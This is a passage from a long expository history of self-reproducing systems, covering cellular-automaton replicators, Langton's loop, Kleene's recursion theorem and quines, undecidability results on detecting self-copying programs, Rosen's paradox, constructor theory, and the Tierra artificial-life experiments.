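Goucher completed such a pattern, the 0E0P metacell, in 2018. A metacell is a large pattern that behaves like one cell of another automaton. The 0E0P metacell receives a number from 0 to 7 from each of its four neighbours, with an empty site counting as 0, and looks up its new state in a table of 8⁴ = 4,096 entries. If the new state is 0, it destroys itself. Otherwise it first builds a copy of itself in every vacant neighbouring site and sends its new state to all its neighbours, then destroys itself. As cp4space explains, the table can make metacells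 imitate any two-state automaton whose cells respond to their eight neighbours. Some of these automata copy every pattern, so the trivial kind of replicator now also exists in the Game of Life, simulated by metacells that are themselves very elaborate replicators.

cp4space's *self replicator caught on video* (2019) reports that Michael Simkin built Remini, a self-propagating pattern, in 2019 from oscillating parts instead of static ones. The latest replicator in LifeWiki's *Quadratic replicator* is Pavel Grankovskiy's, dated 29 November 2021. It covers about 64 times the area of Goucher's metacell and repeats every 3 × 2²³ steps, or about 25 million. If one key glider arrives a single step earlier or later, the pattern instead becomes an oscillator, a spaceship or a gun that fires gliders, or it dies out completely. Nobody has found a small replicator in the Game of Life.

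### What no machine can build

Some configurations can exist only at time zero, because no configuration turns into them. Edward Moore called them Gardens of Eden. Moore in 1962 and John Myhill in 1963 established exactly which cellular automata have them. Burks reprinted their papers in *Essays on Cellular Automata* (1970).

Two different finite patterns are mutually erasable if replacing one with the other, in any surroundings, doesn't change the next configuration, so the information about which one was present is lost. In the Game of Life, for example, a single live cell in the middle of a dead 5-by-5 block dies at once, leaving the same next configuration as an empty block would. Moore proved that an automaton with a mutually erasable pair has a Garden of Eden, and Myhill proved the converse.

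Moore's half comes down to counting. Suppose the automaton has *s* states, each cell looks only at the cells touching it, and two mutually erasable patterns each fill a square of side *k*. Take a large square made up of *m* × *m* such blocks. Since one of the two patterns can always stand in for the other, each block has at most *s*^(*k*²) − 1 contents that make a difference, and the large square has at most

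(*s*^(*k*²) − 1)^(*m*²)

These contents fix the next state of every cell in the square except the outermost ring. The cells inside the ring form a square of side *mk* − 2, which can hold

*s*^((*mk* − 2)²)

different patterns. When *m* is large, the second number is greater. The loss of one pattern per block grows with the area of the square, whereas the loss of the ring grows only with its side. There are then more possible patterns inside the ring than there are pasts to produce them, so some have no past.

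The rule for the students' hats has no Garden of Eden. If two rows differ in finitely many places, the student just to the left of the leftmost difference sees it on one side only, so the next rows differ too. A rule can therefore copy every pattern without losing information.

No machine can build a Garden of Eden, because any pattern a machine builds has a predecessor. Burks showed that machines in the 29-state automaton also cannot build some patterns that do have predecessors. One is a cell in the sensitized state S₀₀₀ surrounded by resting confluent cells. It is not a Garden of Eden, because it can arise at step 3 if the central cell starts in state S and receives no pulses. But confluent cells do not build, so nothing could have put the central cell into state S after the start, and no machine can make the pattern at a later step.

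A "universal" constructor cannot build everything. McMullin pointed out that "universal" means nothing until one names the class of machines the constructor can build, and that universality implies self-reproduction only if the constructor belongs to that class. Von Neumann's class consists of machines whose cells all start at rest, and a designer can easily design a machine outside it by accident. For example, one compact device for crossing two wires in the 29-state automaton contains five clocks that must be running from the start. A constructor that included this device could not build itself without extra steps to assemble and start the clocks. The coded shared wire is bulkier but can start at rest, and Burks judged it superior in this respect.

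### How fast copies can multiply

Moore also found a limit on growth. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so a pattern that starts inside a square of side *L* still lies, after *t* steps, inside a square of side *L* + 2*t*. If each copy needs *a* cells of its own, the number of copies is at most

*N*(*t*) ≤ (*L* + 2*t*)² / *a*

For large *t*, this bound grows with the square of time, and in three dimensions with the cube. No design can keep a population doubling at regular intervals forever, because the population would eventually exceed either bound. Early generations can multiply exponentially while there is free space around them. After that, most of the population has no room to reproduce, and only those near the edge can.

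### Langton's loop

The full constructors are all large because they are general. Christopher Langton studied what self-reproduction requires when a machine only has to build itself. In *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, Langton (1984) presented a loop of 86 cells in an automaton with 8 states per cell. The loop copies itself in 151 steps.

The loop is a modified version of a component that served as a clock in Codd's machine. It consists of a path of cells in state 1 between two walls of cells in state 2. Signals run along the path, each made of a cell in a state from 4 to 7 followed by a cell in state 0. The signals circulate indefinitely, so the loop can store a program without a tape or a device to read one.

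At first the program did not fit. Codd's machine needs six cells of instructions to lengthen a path by one cell, so a loop could never hold a description of a loop its own size. Langton made the loop square, so that it needs instructions for only one side and one corner, which it carries out four times. He also changed the rule so that a single signal, 7 0, lengthens the path by one cell. The whole program is now 7 0 six times and 4 0 twice, and it works as follows:

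1. The signals travel round the loop until they reach the junction where an arm branches off. There each signal splits in two. One copy stays in the loop and the other enters the arm.
2. At the tip of the arm, the six 7 0 signals add six cells and the two 4 0 signals turn the arm left. Each trip of the program round the loop produces one side and one corner.
3. After four sides the arm runs into itself and joins up. The new loop is closed, with a stream of instructions already inside it.
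4. Signals collide at the new junction and produce two others. One travels back to the parent, removes the connection on the way, and starts a new arm at the parent's next corner. The other enters the offspring, breaks through its wall and starts an arm there.
5. At step 151 the offspring is exactly what the parent was at step 0.

Each loop tries to build in all four directions in turn. If another loop is in the way, the blocked loop withdraws its arm and closes off its own path, and the blockage erases its instructions one by one, leaving an empty shell. The colony therefore grows like a coral reef, with live loops around a dead core. According to cp4space, the total number of loops grows with the square of time, while the number that can still reproduce grows only in proportion to time.

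Moore's bound limits the loops' growth early. The loop and its arm fit in a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells. If the population doubled every 151 steps, there would be 524,288 loops after 19 doublings. By then the first loop's influence could have spread over a square at most 5,753 cells wide, which has room for fewer than 385,000 loops of 86 cells.

Others made the loop smaller still. John Byl removed the inner wall in 1989 and needed only 12 cells and 6 states. According to Sipper, the smallest loop that James Reggia and colleagues published in 1993 has 5 cells, also with 6 states. Byl's loop is less flexible than Langton's because it works with only one program, whereas adding more 7 0 signals to Langton's program gives a larger loop that also reproduces. Later researchers developed loops that mutate and evolve.

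### What counts as self-reproduction

The smaller the loop, the harder it is to say why it reproduces itself, as a 5-cell loop is said to, when a single hat in a row of students does not. Burks gave an even simpler case, a two-state rule under which a cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on, so every "on" cell "reproduces". Edward Fredkin's parity rule copies any picture, and has been used to copy a photograph of Fredkin.

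Burks excluded such cases by requiring that a self-reproducing automaton also be a Turing machine. Von Neumann's and Codd's designs meet this requirement because they can contain a universal computer as well as a universal constructor. The requirement sets a definite minimum of complexity, which single cells and crystals do not reach.

A more common requirement was that a self-reproducing configuration be capable of universal construction. Langton objected that this excludes every organism along with the trivial cases. Nobody has shown that any living thing can construct everything in some broad class, and the first self-copying molecules almost certainly could not. Langton's loop shows that a machine can direct its own reproduction without universal construction. Burks's condition has a different weakness, because the computer it requires takes no part in the copying. As Pesavento notes,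 von Neumann observed that a universal constructor does not need to contain a computer. Universality is therefore poor evidence that a pattern does its own copying, though it is good evidence that the pattern is complex.

Langton proposed judging self-reproduction by how the copying happens. The configuration must use its stored information both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy, and the parent must be primarily responsible for producing the offspring. Von Neumann's machine and living cells meet these conditions. So does Langton's loop, which executes its signals at the tip of the arm and duplicates them at the junction. The single hat fails because it contains no instructions.

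Langton's criterion is the better one because it concerns the process itself, but the word "primarily" makes it a matter of degree. Langton accepted this and placed his loops in the middle of a scale that runs from simple molecular copying to von Neumann's constructor. The loop depends heavily on its rule, which duplicates any signal at any junction and which Langton had rewritten to make his instructions short enough. cp4space measures a rule's complexity by the number of bits needed to write out its full table, which is 25,056 for Langton's rule and 18 for the Game of Life. Listing the cells in the loop's rectangle takes only 450 bits. Most entries in the table are never used, and Langton's own list has only a little over two hundred. Even so, a designer can always make a replicator smaller by moving part of its work into the rule, and Langton's criterion does not specify how much of that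 work the rule can do before the replicator no longer counts as reproducing itself.

The criterion may also exclude too much. Sipper describes loops by Ibáñez and colleagues, in a 16-state automaton, that have no stored description to copy. Instead, they inspect their own structure and produce the description while they carry it out. These loops direct their own reproduction, and if they count as self-reproducing, then carrying a description is one way to reproduce and not part of what reproduction means.

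## Self-reference and the recursion theorem, 1938–1988

A program can print its own code by inspecting the file that contains it, or without looking at the file, if it carries enough information to work out its whole text. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the second method is possible, ten years before von Neumann's first lecture on self-reproduction. As *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out, his proof in essence constructs a self-reproducing program, although nobody had yet built a computer to run it.

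Kleene needed the recursion theorem for a paper on notations for infinite ordinal numbers and was not thinking about reproduction. Moschovakis (2010) writes in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene stated and proved it in the last two lines of a section, without announcing it. When students later asked how he had found the proof, he said he had just "fiddled around" with a lemma.

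### The theorem in two forms

Every program has a number, as Turing's table did, so one program can take another's number as input. Write {*e*}(*y*) for the output of program number *e* on input *y*. If the program never halts on *y*, this output is undefined. An equation between two outputs means that they are equal or that both are undefined. Logicians use the theorem in two forms:

- **Own-code form.** For every computable *Q*(*x*, *y*) there is a program *e* such that {*e*}(*y*) = *Q*(*e*, *y*) for every *y*.
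- **Fixed-point form.** For every computable *f* that halts on all inputs, there is a program *e* such that {*e*}(*y*) = {*f*(*e*)}(*y*) for every *y*.

In the own-code form, *Q* specifies what a program numbered *x* should do with the input *y*, and some program does this with its own number as *x*. In the fixed-point form, *f* is a mechanical procedure that turns any program into another, and some program behaves the same after *f* changes it.

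The proof uses Kleene's lemma about fixing an input, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* calls the s-m-n theorem. It supplies a computable function *S* for which

{*S*(*p*, *x*)}(*y*) = {*p*}(*x*, *y*)

A programmer can get the same effect by adding a line at the top of program *p* that sets its first variable to *x*. Now take any computable *Q*. The instruction "given *t* and *y*, compute *Q*(*S*(*t*, *t*), *y*)" is itself a program, so it has a number *p*. Let *e* = *S*(*p*, *p*). Then

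{*e*}(*y*) = {*p*}(*p*, *y*) = *Q*(*S*(*p*, *p*), *y*) = *Q*(*e*, *y*)

The first step applies the lemma, the second the definition of *p*, and the third the definition of *e*. There is no regress, because *e* contains *p* and computes its own number from it, rather than containing that number.

For the fixed-point form, let *Q*(*x*, *y*) = {*f*(*x*)}(*y*). This *Q* computes *f*(*x*) and then runs the resulting program, so it needs a universal program. The own-code form does not need a universal program. Moss proves that form in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs* by writing explicit programs for a simple machine whose registers hold words.

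The fixed-point form guarantees a program that computes the same function after *f* is applied, though *f* may change the program itself. If *f*(*x*) = *x* + 1, for example, *f* changes every program, but two consecutive programs somewhere in the numbering compute the same function. The fixed point may be useless. If *f* puts an endless loop at the start of every program, its only fixed points are programs that never halt. The theorem also means that no mechanical procedure for modifying programs can improve the behaviour of every program, because at least one will behave as before, but a procedure could still improve all the programs that anyone cares about.

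The own-code form of the theorem gives a program its own text but no knowledge of what the text does. If *Q*(*x*, *y*) = {*x*}(*y*) + 1, for example, the program runs its own code on its input and adds 1 to the result. Any output would have to be one greater than itself, so the program never halts. Lecture notes from the University of South Carolina cite the theorem against the old objection that machines cannot be self-aware, but the theorem answers that objection only if self-awareness means having a copy of one's own text. The difference between having a program's text and knowing what it does also matters for *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), which applies the theorem to language models.

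### A working quine

If *Q*(*x*, *y*) = *x*, the own-code form yields a program that outputs its own number. A program that takes no input and prints its own text is a quine, named after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied indirect self-reference. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* has a two-line example in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
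```

The first line stores a string under the name s. In the second line, the % operator uses the s on its left as a template and replaces the template's %r with a quoted copy of the s on its right. Python also turns \n into a line break and %% into a single %. The program therefore prints "s = ", the quoted string, and then the second line, which together are its own source code.

The parts correspond to those of von Neumann's machine:

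| Von Neumann's machine | The quine |
|---|---|
| description | the string s |
| empty place for a tape | the gap %r |
| copier | the step that puts s into the gap, uninterpreted |
| constructor | the step that writes out the rest of the template |
| controller | the second line, which starts both steps |

The correspondence extends to mutations. Python ignores anything after #, so adding a comment doesn't affect what the program does. If someone adds "# adder" to the end of the second line, the program still prints the original quine, and the comment is lost, just as a change to a machine's body is not inherited. If they instead add "\n# adder" to the end of the string, the offspring has a third line containing the comment, and so do all its descendants.

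The quine matches von Neumann's automaton only loosely because the Python interpreter does the building. Von Neumann's description covers the constructor itself, whereas the string s does not describe how to fill a template or print a line. The interpreter, a far larger program, does both, and the quine does not reproduce it. The quine's output is also only text, which does nothing until someone runs it.

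As with Langton's loop, a designer can shrink the replicator by leaving more of the work to its surroundings. In many languages a number is a complete program whose value is itself, so a single digit is a quine. An empty file, which prints nothing, won the prize for "worst abuse of the rules" in a C programming contest as the world's smallest self-reproducing program.

### Lee's machine and Myhill's offspring

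In 1963 C. Y. Lee described a Turing machine that prints its own code, and James Thatcher constructed another for the same symposium. A Turing machine has no interpreter to fill in a template, so its own table has to do it. *The Recursion Theorem* (Finlayson, 2025) explains a way to do this with two parts. The first part only writes a fixed string, the description of the second part. The second part reads that string on the tape, works out what machine would have written it, and puts the description of that machine in front, so that the tape describes both parts. The second part computes the first part's description because storing it would require each part to contain the other.

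A machine may also leave scratch work on the tape next to its output. Moschovakis removes it with a second use of self-reference. Let tidy(*e*) be the number of a machine that computes the same function as machine *e* and then erases everything except the output. By the recursion theorem, some machine *z* outputs tidy(*z*). Machine tidy(*z*) therefore also outputs tidy(*z*), its own number, and leaves the rest of the tape blank.

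John Myhill's 1964 abstract theory of self-reproduction also covers machines whose offspring differ from them, including a line of descent in which each machine can prove more than its parent. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that there is always more to prove, and the recursion theorem provides a concrete example. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes a machine *R* that obtains its own code, writes down the statement "*R* does not accept the input 0", and searches all possible proofs for one that proves it. If *R* finds one, it accepts, which makes the statement false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot contain such a proof, so *R* searches for ever and never accepts, and the statement is true but unprovable in that system.

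A mechanical procedure can produce this statement, so such a line of machines can be built. A machine that proves theorems from a list of axioms can write down the unprovable statement for its own list. It then builds a successor with this statement as an extra axiom and the same instructions for building another successor. The successor can prove everything the original machine can and at least one more statement.

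The offspring improve only in the set of theorems that follow from their axioms. They need not find proofs any faster, and they gain no other skill. The parent cannot prove the statement it adds, and if the first machine's axioms are unsound, the additions may be false. The original design also determines all the growth, since one program could simulate every generation and list everything that any of them will prove. Even so, these machines are a counterexample to the idea that a product must be inferior to its maker, and the set of theorems is an exact measure of improvement, unlike von Neumann's notion of complication.

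### Case's generations

John Case studied automata that each contain a Turing machine, which determines their offspring. In 1974 he showed that a line of descent can end in a sterile descendant after any chosen number of generations, start to repeat after any chosen delay and with any chosen period, or go on without ever repeating.

For programs, the own-code form produces all of these. Let *Q*(*x*, *k*) = *S*(*x*, *g*(*k*)), where *k* is a generation counter and *g* is a rule for its next value. The theorem supplies a program *e* such that *S*(*e*, *k*), which is *e* with the counter set to *k*, outputs *S*(*e*, *g*(*k*)). Starting from *k* = 0, the rule determines what happens:

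| Next value of the counter | Descendants |
|---|---|
| *k* | all identical |
| *k* + 1, but 0 after *n* − 1 | repeat every *n* generations |
| *k* + 1, but *m* after *m* + *n* − 1 | repeat every *n* generations after a delay of *m* |
| *k* + 1, with no output at *k* = *m* | sterile at generation *m* |
| *k* + 1 | never repeat |

Programmers have written cycles of programs in which each program prints the next in a different language. One cycle begins with a Ruby program that prints a Scala program, and returns to the original after 128 languages.

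Case also proved that many questions about descendants have no general method of solution. Sipper gives the example of deciding whether a line without sterile members ever becomes periodic. For any computation, the counter can be made to increase at generation *k* if the computation has not halted within *k* steps, and to stay the same otherwise. The line then becomes periodic if and only if the computation halts, so a method for recognising such lines would also decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Turing's work of 1936 had already shown that no method can solve this halting problem.

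### Rosen's paradox

In 1959 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the notion of a self-reproducing automaton "appears to contain an internal inconsistency". Löfgren (1968), in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*, analyses the argument. An automaton turns inputs into products, so one can treat it as a function Φ. If it makes itself from the input A, then Φ(A) = Φ, and the function is one of its own values. That seems circular, because defining a function normally requires knowing what values it can take.

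Löfgren made the circularity exact. In set theory a function is a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and an output, and the standard definition of the pair (A, Φ) is the set {{A}, {A, Φ}}. If Φ(A) = Φ, then

Φ ∈ {A, Φ} ∈ (A, Φ) ∈ Φ

so Φ is a member of a member of a member of itself. The axiom of restriction, a common axiom of set theory, rules out such cycles.

In 1966 Guttman replied that the difficulty disappears if the parent differs at all from its offspring. Löfgren found a gap in this argument. Suppose the parent Φ* produces Φ and differs from it only by lacking some of Φ's pairs. The pair (A, Φ) belongs to Φ*, so it also belongs to Φ, which recreates the cycle.

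Löfgren answered that a cycle is not a contradiction. If the other axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain so whether one adds the axiom of restriction or its negation. He defined the strictest kind of self-reproducing entity and proved that it is the same thing as a set whose only member is itself. Set theorists already knew that Quine's New Foundations, a version of set theory, can consistently include such a set. Entities that reproduce themselves in this complete sense are therefore possible, but ordinary mathematics cannot prove that they exist.

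A simpler reply is that a self-reproducing machine does not produce its own function. A program that prints its own number outputs that number, which is different from the function it computes. Likewise, von Neumann's machine produces a second machine that behaves like the first. Löfgren accepted that ordinary reproduction raises no logical difficulty, and added that this follows easily from Kleene's theorem. He thought complete reproduction would matter for a theory of how reproduction evolved. But such a theory would start from chemistry that did not yet reproduce, so it would not obviously need anything that explains itself.

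Rosen's paradox therefore counts against one definition of self-reproduction, not against the possibility of self-reproducing machines. In a message forwarded by Rose (2006) in *Robert Rosen's modeling paradigm*, his daughter Judith Rosen later maintained that he had never denied that machines could reproduce, only that such machines would be alive, but this is hard to reconcile with the sentence from 1959.

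### Recognising self-copying programs

The own-code form also limits what anyone can find out about self-copying programs. *Computer Viruses* (2019) uses it to generate them in theory: one specifies what a program with text *x* should do in surroundings *y*, and the theorem supplies a program that does it with its own text. In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can detect all such programs. Suppose that a detector always halts and always gives the right verdict. Someone could then write a program that does the following:

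1. It obtains its own code.
2. It runs the detector on that code.
3. If the verdict is "copies itself", it stops. Otherwise, it prints its own code.

Whichever verdict the detector gives is wrong, so it cannot exist. Sayama (2006), in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, objects that this argument has little to do with copying, because it works for any other behaviour.

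Rice's theorem of 1953 establishes more generally that no method can decide a property that depends only on the function a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives this from the fixed-point form of the recursion theorem. Suppose a method could decide such a property. Let *a* be a program that has the property and *b* a program that lacks it, and let *f*(*x*) be *b* if program *x* has the property and *a* if it does not. By the recursion theorem, some program *e* computes the same function as *f*(*e*), so both have the property or both lack it. This is a contradiction, because *f*(*e*) has the property exactly when *e* lacks it.

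Rice's theorem, however, does not cover self-copying, because self-copying depends on a program's text as well as its output. The Python quine and the variant with a comment on its second line compute the same function, since both print the original quine, but only the original prints itself. Cohen's argument therefore has to give the program access to its own code.

The result rules out a detector that is right about every program, but useful detectors are still possible. Running a program until it copies itself confirms that it does, and running it for a million steps shows whether it copies itself within that limit. The difficult cases are programs that are still running and have printed nothing.

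In 1988 Leonard Adleman proved a stronger result for a different definition. He modelled a virus as a computable function that turns every program into an infected one, and showed that even a device that could solve the halting problem could not always recognise such functions. A virus has to halt on every program it could infect, so a checker would have to settle infinitely many halting questions.

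### The halting problem and construction

Sayama thinks self-reproduction is more deeply connected to undecidability than Cohen's proof suggests. Suppose a machine M′ could decide, for any program *p*, whether *p* halts when its input is its own description. The usual proof modifies M′ so that it halts exactly when *p* does not. Turing avoided this kind of reversal because it might make readers feel that "there must be something wrong". Instead, he traced what a machine would have to do when it reached its own description.

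In Sayama's version, M′ receives its own description, so it has to work out what M′ does with that description, which means working out what M′ does with it, and so on. Von Neumann's machine has the same form if "work out the behaviour of" is replaced with "construct". A machine with its tape constructs a machine with the same tape, which constructs another. The controller's last step, attaching a copy of the tape to the new machine, corresponds to giving a program its own description as input. A quine doesn't start such a chain because it stops after printing an inert text. Sayama attributes the undecidability of the halting problem to this endless chain. He suggests that one can interpret an organism as an attempt to solve the halting problem for itself. Such an attempt never finishes, which he thinks agrees well with the fact that life has gone on reproducing for so long.

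The resemblance is real, but it explains less than Sayama claims. The endless chain appears only if M′ simulates the program it examines, while the usual proof also rules out every other method, including those that would never enter the chain. It is also easy to tell whether a line of exact copies will end. Each machine is like its parent, so the line continues forever if it has enough room and material. Case's generations provide a closer link, because whether that line ends depends on an arbitrary computation.

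### What an existence theorem leaves out

Kleene's theorem puts no limit on a program's size or running time. In the proof, the program *e* contains *p* twice, once as code to run and once as data. The Python quine is similar, with 21 of its 39 visible characters inside the quotation marks. Running time can be a greater obstacle than size, as it is for Codd's machine. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* mentions a long series of programmers who have worked on practical versions of Kleene's construction.

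The theorem also assumes that the parts are available. A Turing machine can write any string in its alphabet, including its own description, but a constructor may not be able to build a copy of itself. In the late 1960s Alvy Ray Smith showed that a cellular automaton capable of universal computation can also contain self-reproducing machines. His existence proof did not provide a machine that anyone could run. According to Sipper, it took two pages, whereas von Neumann's construction took a book.

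The theorem concerns exact copies and does not address errors. If a single character of a quine's string changes, the offspring may be different or may not run. Programmers have written quines that still print the intact original after losing any one character, but the code is much more convoluted.

The recursion theorem guarantees that a self-copying program exists, but it doesn't explain why any process would find one. Someone typing 39 characters at random from the 95 printable ones would produce the Python quine less than once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. The odds are far better in a language with shorter self-copiers, so the chance that one arises unaided depends on the language, just as von Neumann's threshold depends on the list of parts.

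## Inheritance and evolution in self-reproducing programs, from 1977

Von Neumann's machine, Langton's loop and the quine all carry a description of themselves. In 1977 Richard Laing published designs for machines that instead reproduce by self-inspection, examining their own bodies to find out what to build. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes them as chains of molecule-like parts that slid along one another, changed state and detected each other's changes. A machine can inspect even its inspecting parts if it has two of them, because each can examine the other.

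Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, give the simple example of a machine that scans itself line by line and prints a copy as it scans, so a separate, complete description never exists. Reproduction therefore doesn't logically require a machine to carry a description of itself. All living cells carry one anyway, probably for reasons of accuracy and inheritance.

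### The advantages of a carried description

Von Neumann used a tape mainly because it stays unchanged while a machine reads it. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* (1999), points out that the copier B also works by inspection, since it reads the tape and duplicates what it finds. Von Neumann's design therefore still relies on inspection, but only of the tape, which is the easiest part to inspect.

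A description also doesn't have to resemble the machine it describes. If it lists building steps in order, a change to an early step can reshape the whole machine, while a change to a late step adjusts a detail. Mutations then have effects of many sizes, which gives selection a wider range of variants to act on.

The two methods also differ in what the offspring inherit. A machine with a tape does not pass on damage to its adder, but an inspecting machine would copy every fault its body had acquired. The tape also has a section, the description of D, that can mutate without endangering reproduction. Taylor notes that an inspecting machine may have no such section, but that von Neumann never proved that inspection rules out open-ended evolution.

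### Marletto's argument

In *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014), the physicist Chiara Marletto argues that accurate self-reproduction needs a stored description. She was answering physicists such as Eugene Wigner, who had claimed that organisms could reproduce accurately only if the laws of motion were tailored to that purpose. Marletto works in constructor theory, a proposed way of doing physics that states every law in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible.

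In this theory, laws contain no design if the materials they supply in abundance, such as water and small molecules, can perform only a few simple tasks, and those only roughly. A law that copied the atoms of a bacterium onto nearby matter would contain design. Under laws without design, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nothing in the raw materials performs a complicated task accurately, so a machine that does so must break the task into simple steps. The same steps could serve many other tasks. The machine therefore needs a program that specifies which steps to take, as well as a general mechanism that carries them out.
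2. Every machine wears out, so something has to renew the program and the mechanism before they fail. The laws cannot supply a new program, and a recipe for making the program would itself need a recipe. The machine must therefore copy the old program blindly, one unit at a time.
3. Copying produces errors, and accuracy can improve without limit only if the machine corrects them. It can do this only if the units take separate values, as letters do. If every intermediate value were allowed, a slightly wrong unit would look like a correct one.
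4. A self-reproducing machine has the task of building itself. It must therefore contain a digital program, a copier for the program, and a builder that follows it.

Von Neumann had shown that this arrangement is sufficient, and Marletto concludes that it is also necessary. Conversely, a program can be copied accurately over many generations only if it belongs to a machine that rebuilds the copier. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) restates the result and proposes experiments to test it.

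Marletto's argument depends heavily on the word "accurate", which here means as close to perfection as one likes. She accepts that short strands of RNA can copy themselves crudely without any such machinery, and that this is enough to start natural selection if each kind leaves at least one viable offspring on average. She objects to inspection because a scanner examining a bacterium has no recipe to check against, so it can't tell a fault from a feature. This objection has less force if the whole body consists of standard units that a machine can copy one at a time. Computer programs have such bodies, which in effect serve as their own tapes.

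### Why the design does not guarantee growth

McMullin reads von Neumann as wanting to explain how complexity grows, and as studying reproduction as a means to that end. *From Idea to Reality* supports this reading, describing his goal as machines that could perform useful tasks besides reproducing, and whose tasks could become more complex as the machines evolved. Taylor complains that later researchers argued about how much of the copying a rule may do, when von Neumann's own test for nontrivial reproduction was whether offspring can inherit changes. Sayama and Nehaniv adopt this test, and by their account Langton's loop fails it.

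A population of machines that pass the test will not necessarily evolve. According to Sayama and Nehaniv, Darwinian evolution also needs inherited differences that affect reproductive success, limited lifetimes, and limited space and resources. Von Neumann's machine in the 29-state automaton lacks even a source of variation, because the automaton's rule always operates without error. The design permits growth, since the same A, B and C can build a machine with any D, but nothing in it produces a better D or favours one that appears.

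Adding random errors creates a different problem. A constructor consists of many parts that depend on one another, and most changes to any of them stop it from working. Let a description have *n* symbols that all matter, and let the copier get each one wrong with probability *u*. The probability that a copy is intact is then

(1 − *u*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*un*)

If every machine has two offspring, at least half of the copies must be intact for the population to last, so *n* can be at most about 0.69/*u*. With one error per 1,000 symbols, the limit is about 690 symbols. Buckley's replicator has a tape of 294,844 cells, so a copy made at that rate would contain nearly 300 errors. If every cell mattered, the copier could make no more than one error in about 425,000 cells. A population can therefore grow more complex only if copying becomes more accurate or many of the added symbols can change without harm.

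### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, set out to observe evolution in programs that copy themselves. He considered ordinary machine code too brittle because almost any random change stops a program from working. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with a language designed to survive mutation. The language has only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. A jump instruction is followed by a short pattern instead of an address. The pattern is made of two kinds of "do nothing" instruction, written 0 and 1, and execution moves to the nearest place with the opposite pattern. For example, a jump followed by 0001 goes to 1110.

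Ray wrote one 80-instruction program, called the ancestor. It finds the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of memory that size. It then copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as a separate program with its own simulated processor. The memory holds 60,000 instructions. When it is nearly full, a routine called the reaper removes programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that have made the most errors. The system also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and flips other bits at random throughout the memory.

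Tierra has no explicit measure of fitness. Programs become common if they copy themselves quickly or avoid the reaper. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed, and Ray traced the origin of one to a single flipped bit. The pattern 1100 marks the ancestor's copying routine. A mutation changed it to 1110, the mark for the end of the program, so the mutant measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only the first 45. The offspring had no copying routine, but it could use a neighbour's because Tierra lets programs read and execute each other's code, though not overwrite it.

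Other programs then evolved in response:

| Length | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 80 | the ancestor |
| 45 | a parasite that uses a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | a parasite that overcomes this resistance |
| 80 | a hyper-parasite that takes over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | reproduces only next to similar programs |
| 27 | cheats by intercepting jumps between such neighbours |

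The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine doesn't return control. It replaces the parasite's stored location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction.

Taylor uses Tierra to test the distinction between inspection and description. Tierra's ancestor program measures and copies itself, so McMullin and Ibáñez's group classed Tierra's programs as self-inspecting. Taylor disagrees, because he sees the stored instructions as the tape and the behaviour they produce when run as the body. The simulated computer acts as the constructor A and the controller C, so a Tierra program corresponds to the tape φ(B + D). The programs can therefore inherit changes to D, as von Neumann's machines can, but they cannot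 evolve a new way of interpreting instructions.

Taylor also sees a drawback in having B on the tape, where mutations and other programs can damage it. Tierra has to forbid programs from overwriting each other, which limits how they can interact. Taylor suggests starting evolution from something like φ(D) instead, with the environment doing the copying. Selection would then require different versions to have other properties that affected their survival.

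### Length without complexity

Tierra's programs changed length a great deal. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported a self-copying program of 22 instructions that reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. In one of Ray's runs, where the rules favoured long programs, programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions. Two populations died out after their dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suspected that hardly any program of that length could copy itself faithfully at the existing mutation rate, which roughly fits the limit calculated above.

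Length says little about complexity, however. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured how much of a program its behaviour actually fixes. If ω(*s*) of the possible programs of length *s* behave in the same way as program *x*, then for large *s* its complexity, counted in instructions, is

*C*(*x*) = *s* − log₃₂ ω(*s*)

For example, if 20 instructions of an 80-instruction program could be anything without changing its behaviour, the program has a complexity of 60. A random jumble of instructions that does nothing has a complexity of zero, because almost every other jumble does nothing too. This measure is closer to von Neumann's "complication" than the length of the shortest description is. It still depends on what counts as the same behaviour, which Standish judged by pairing each program with every other program in his sample and looking at how they interacted.

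He analysed a run of 6 billion instructions in which longer programs received proportionally more processor time, so that length was no disadvantage. The longest program grew from 80 to 526 instructions by the time 1.4 billion had been executed. None of the 26 types of behaviour he found was more complex than the ancestor, whose complexity was about 70 instructions. A 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion steps had a complexity of only about 34, so most of its length made no difference to what it did. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* reports a later experiment that also showed no open-ended growth in complexity, and suggests measuring the complexity of the whole ecosystem instead of single programs.

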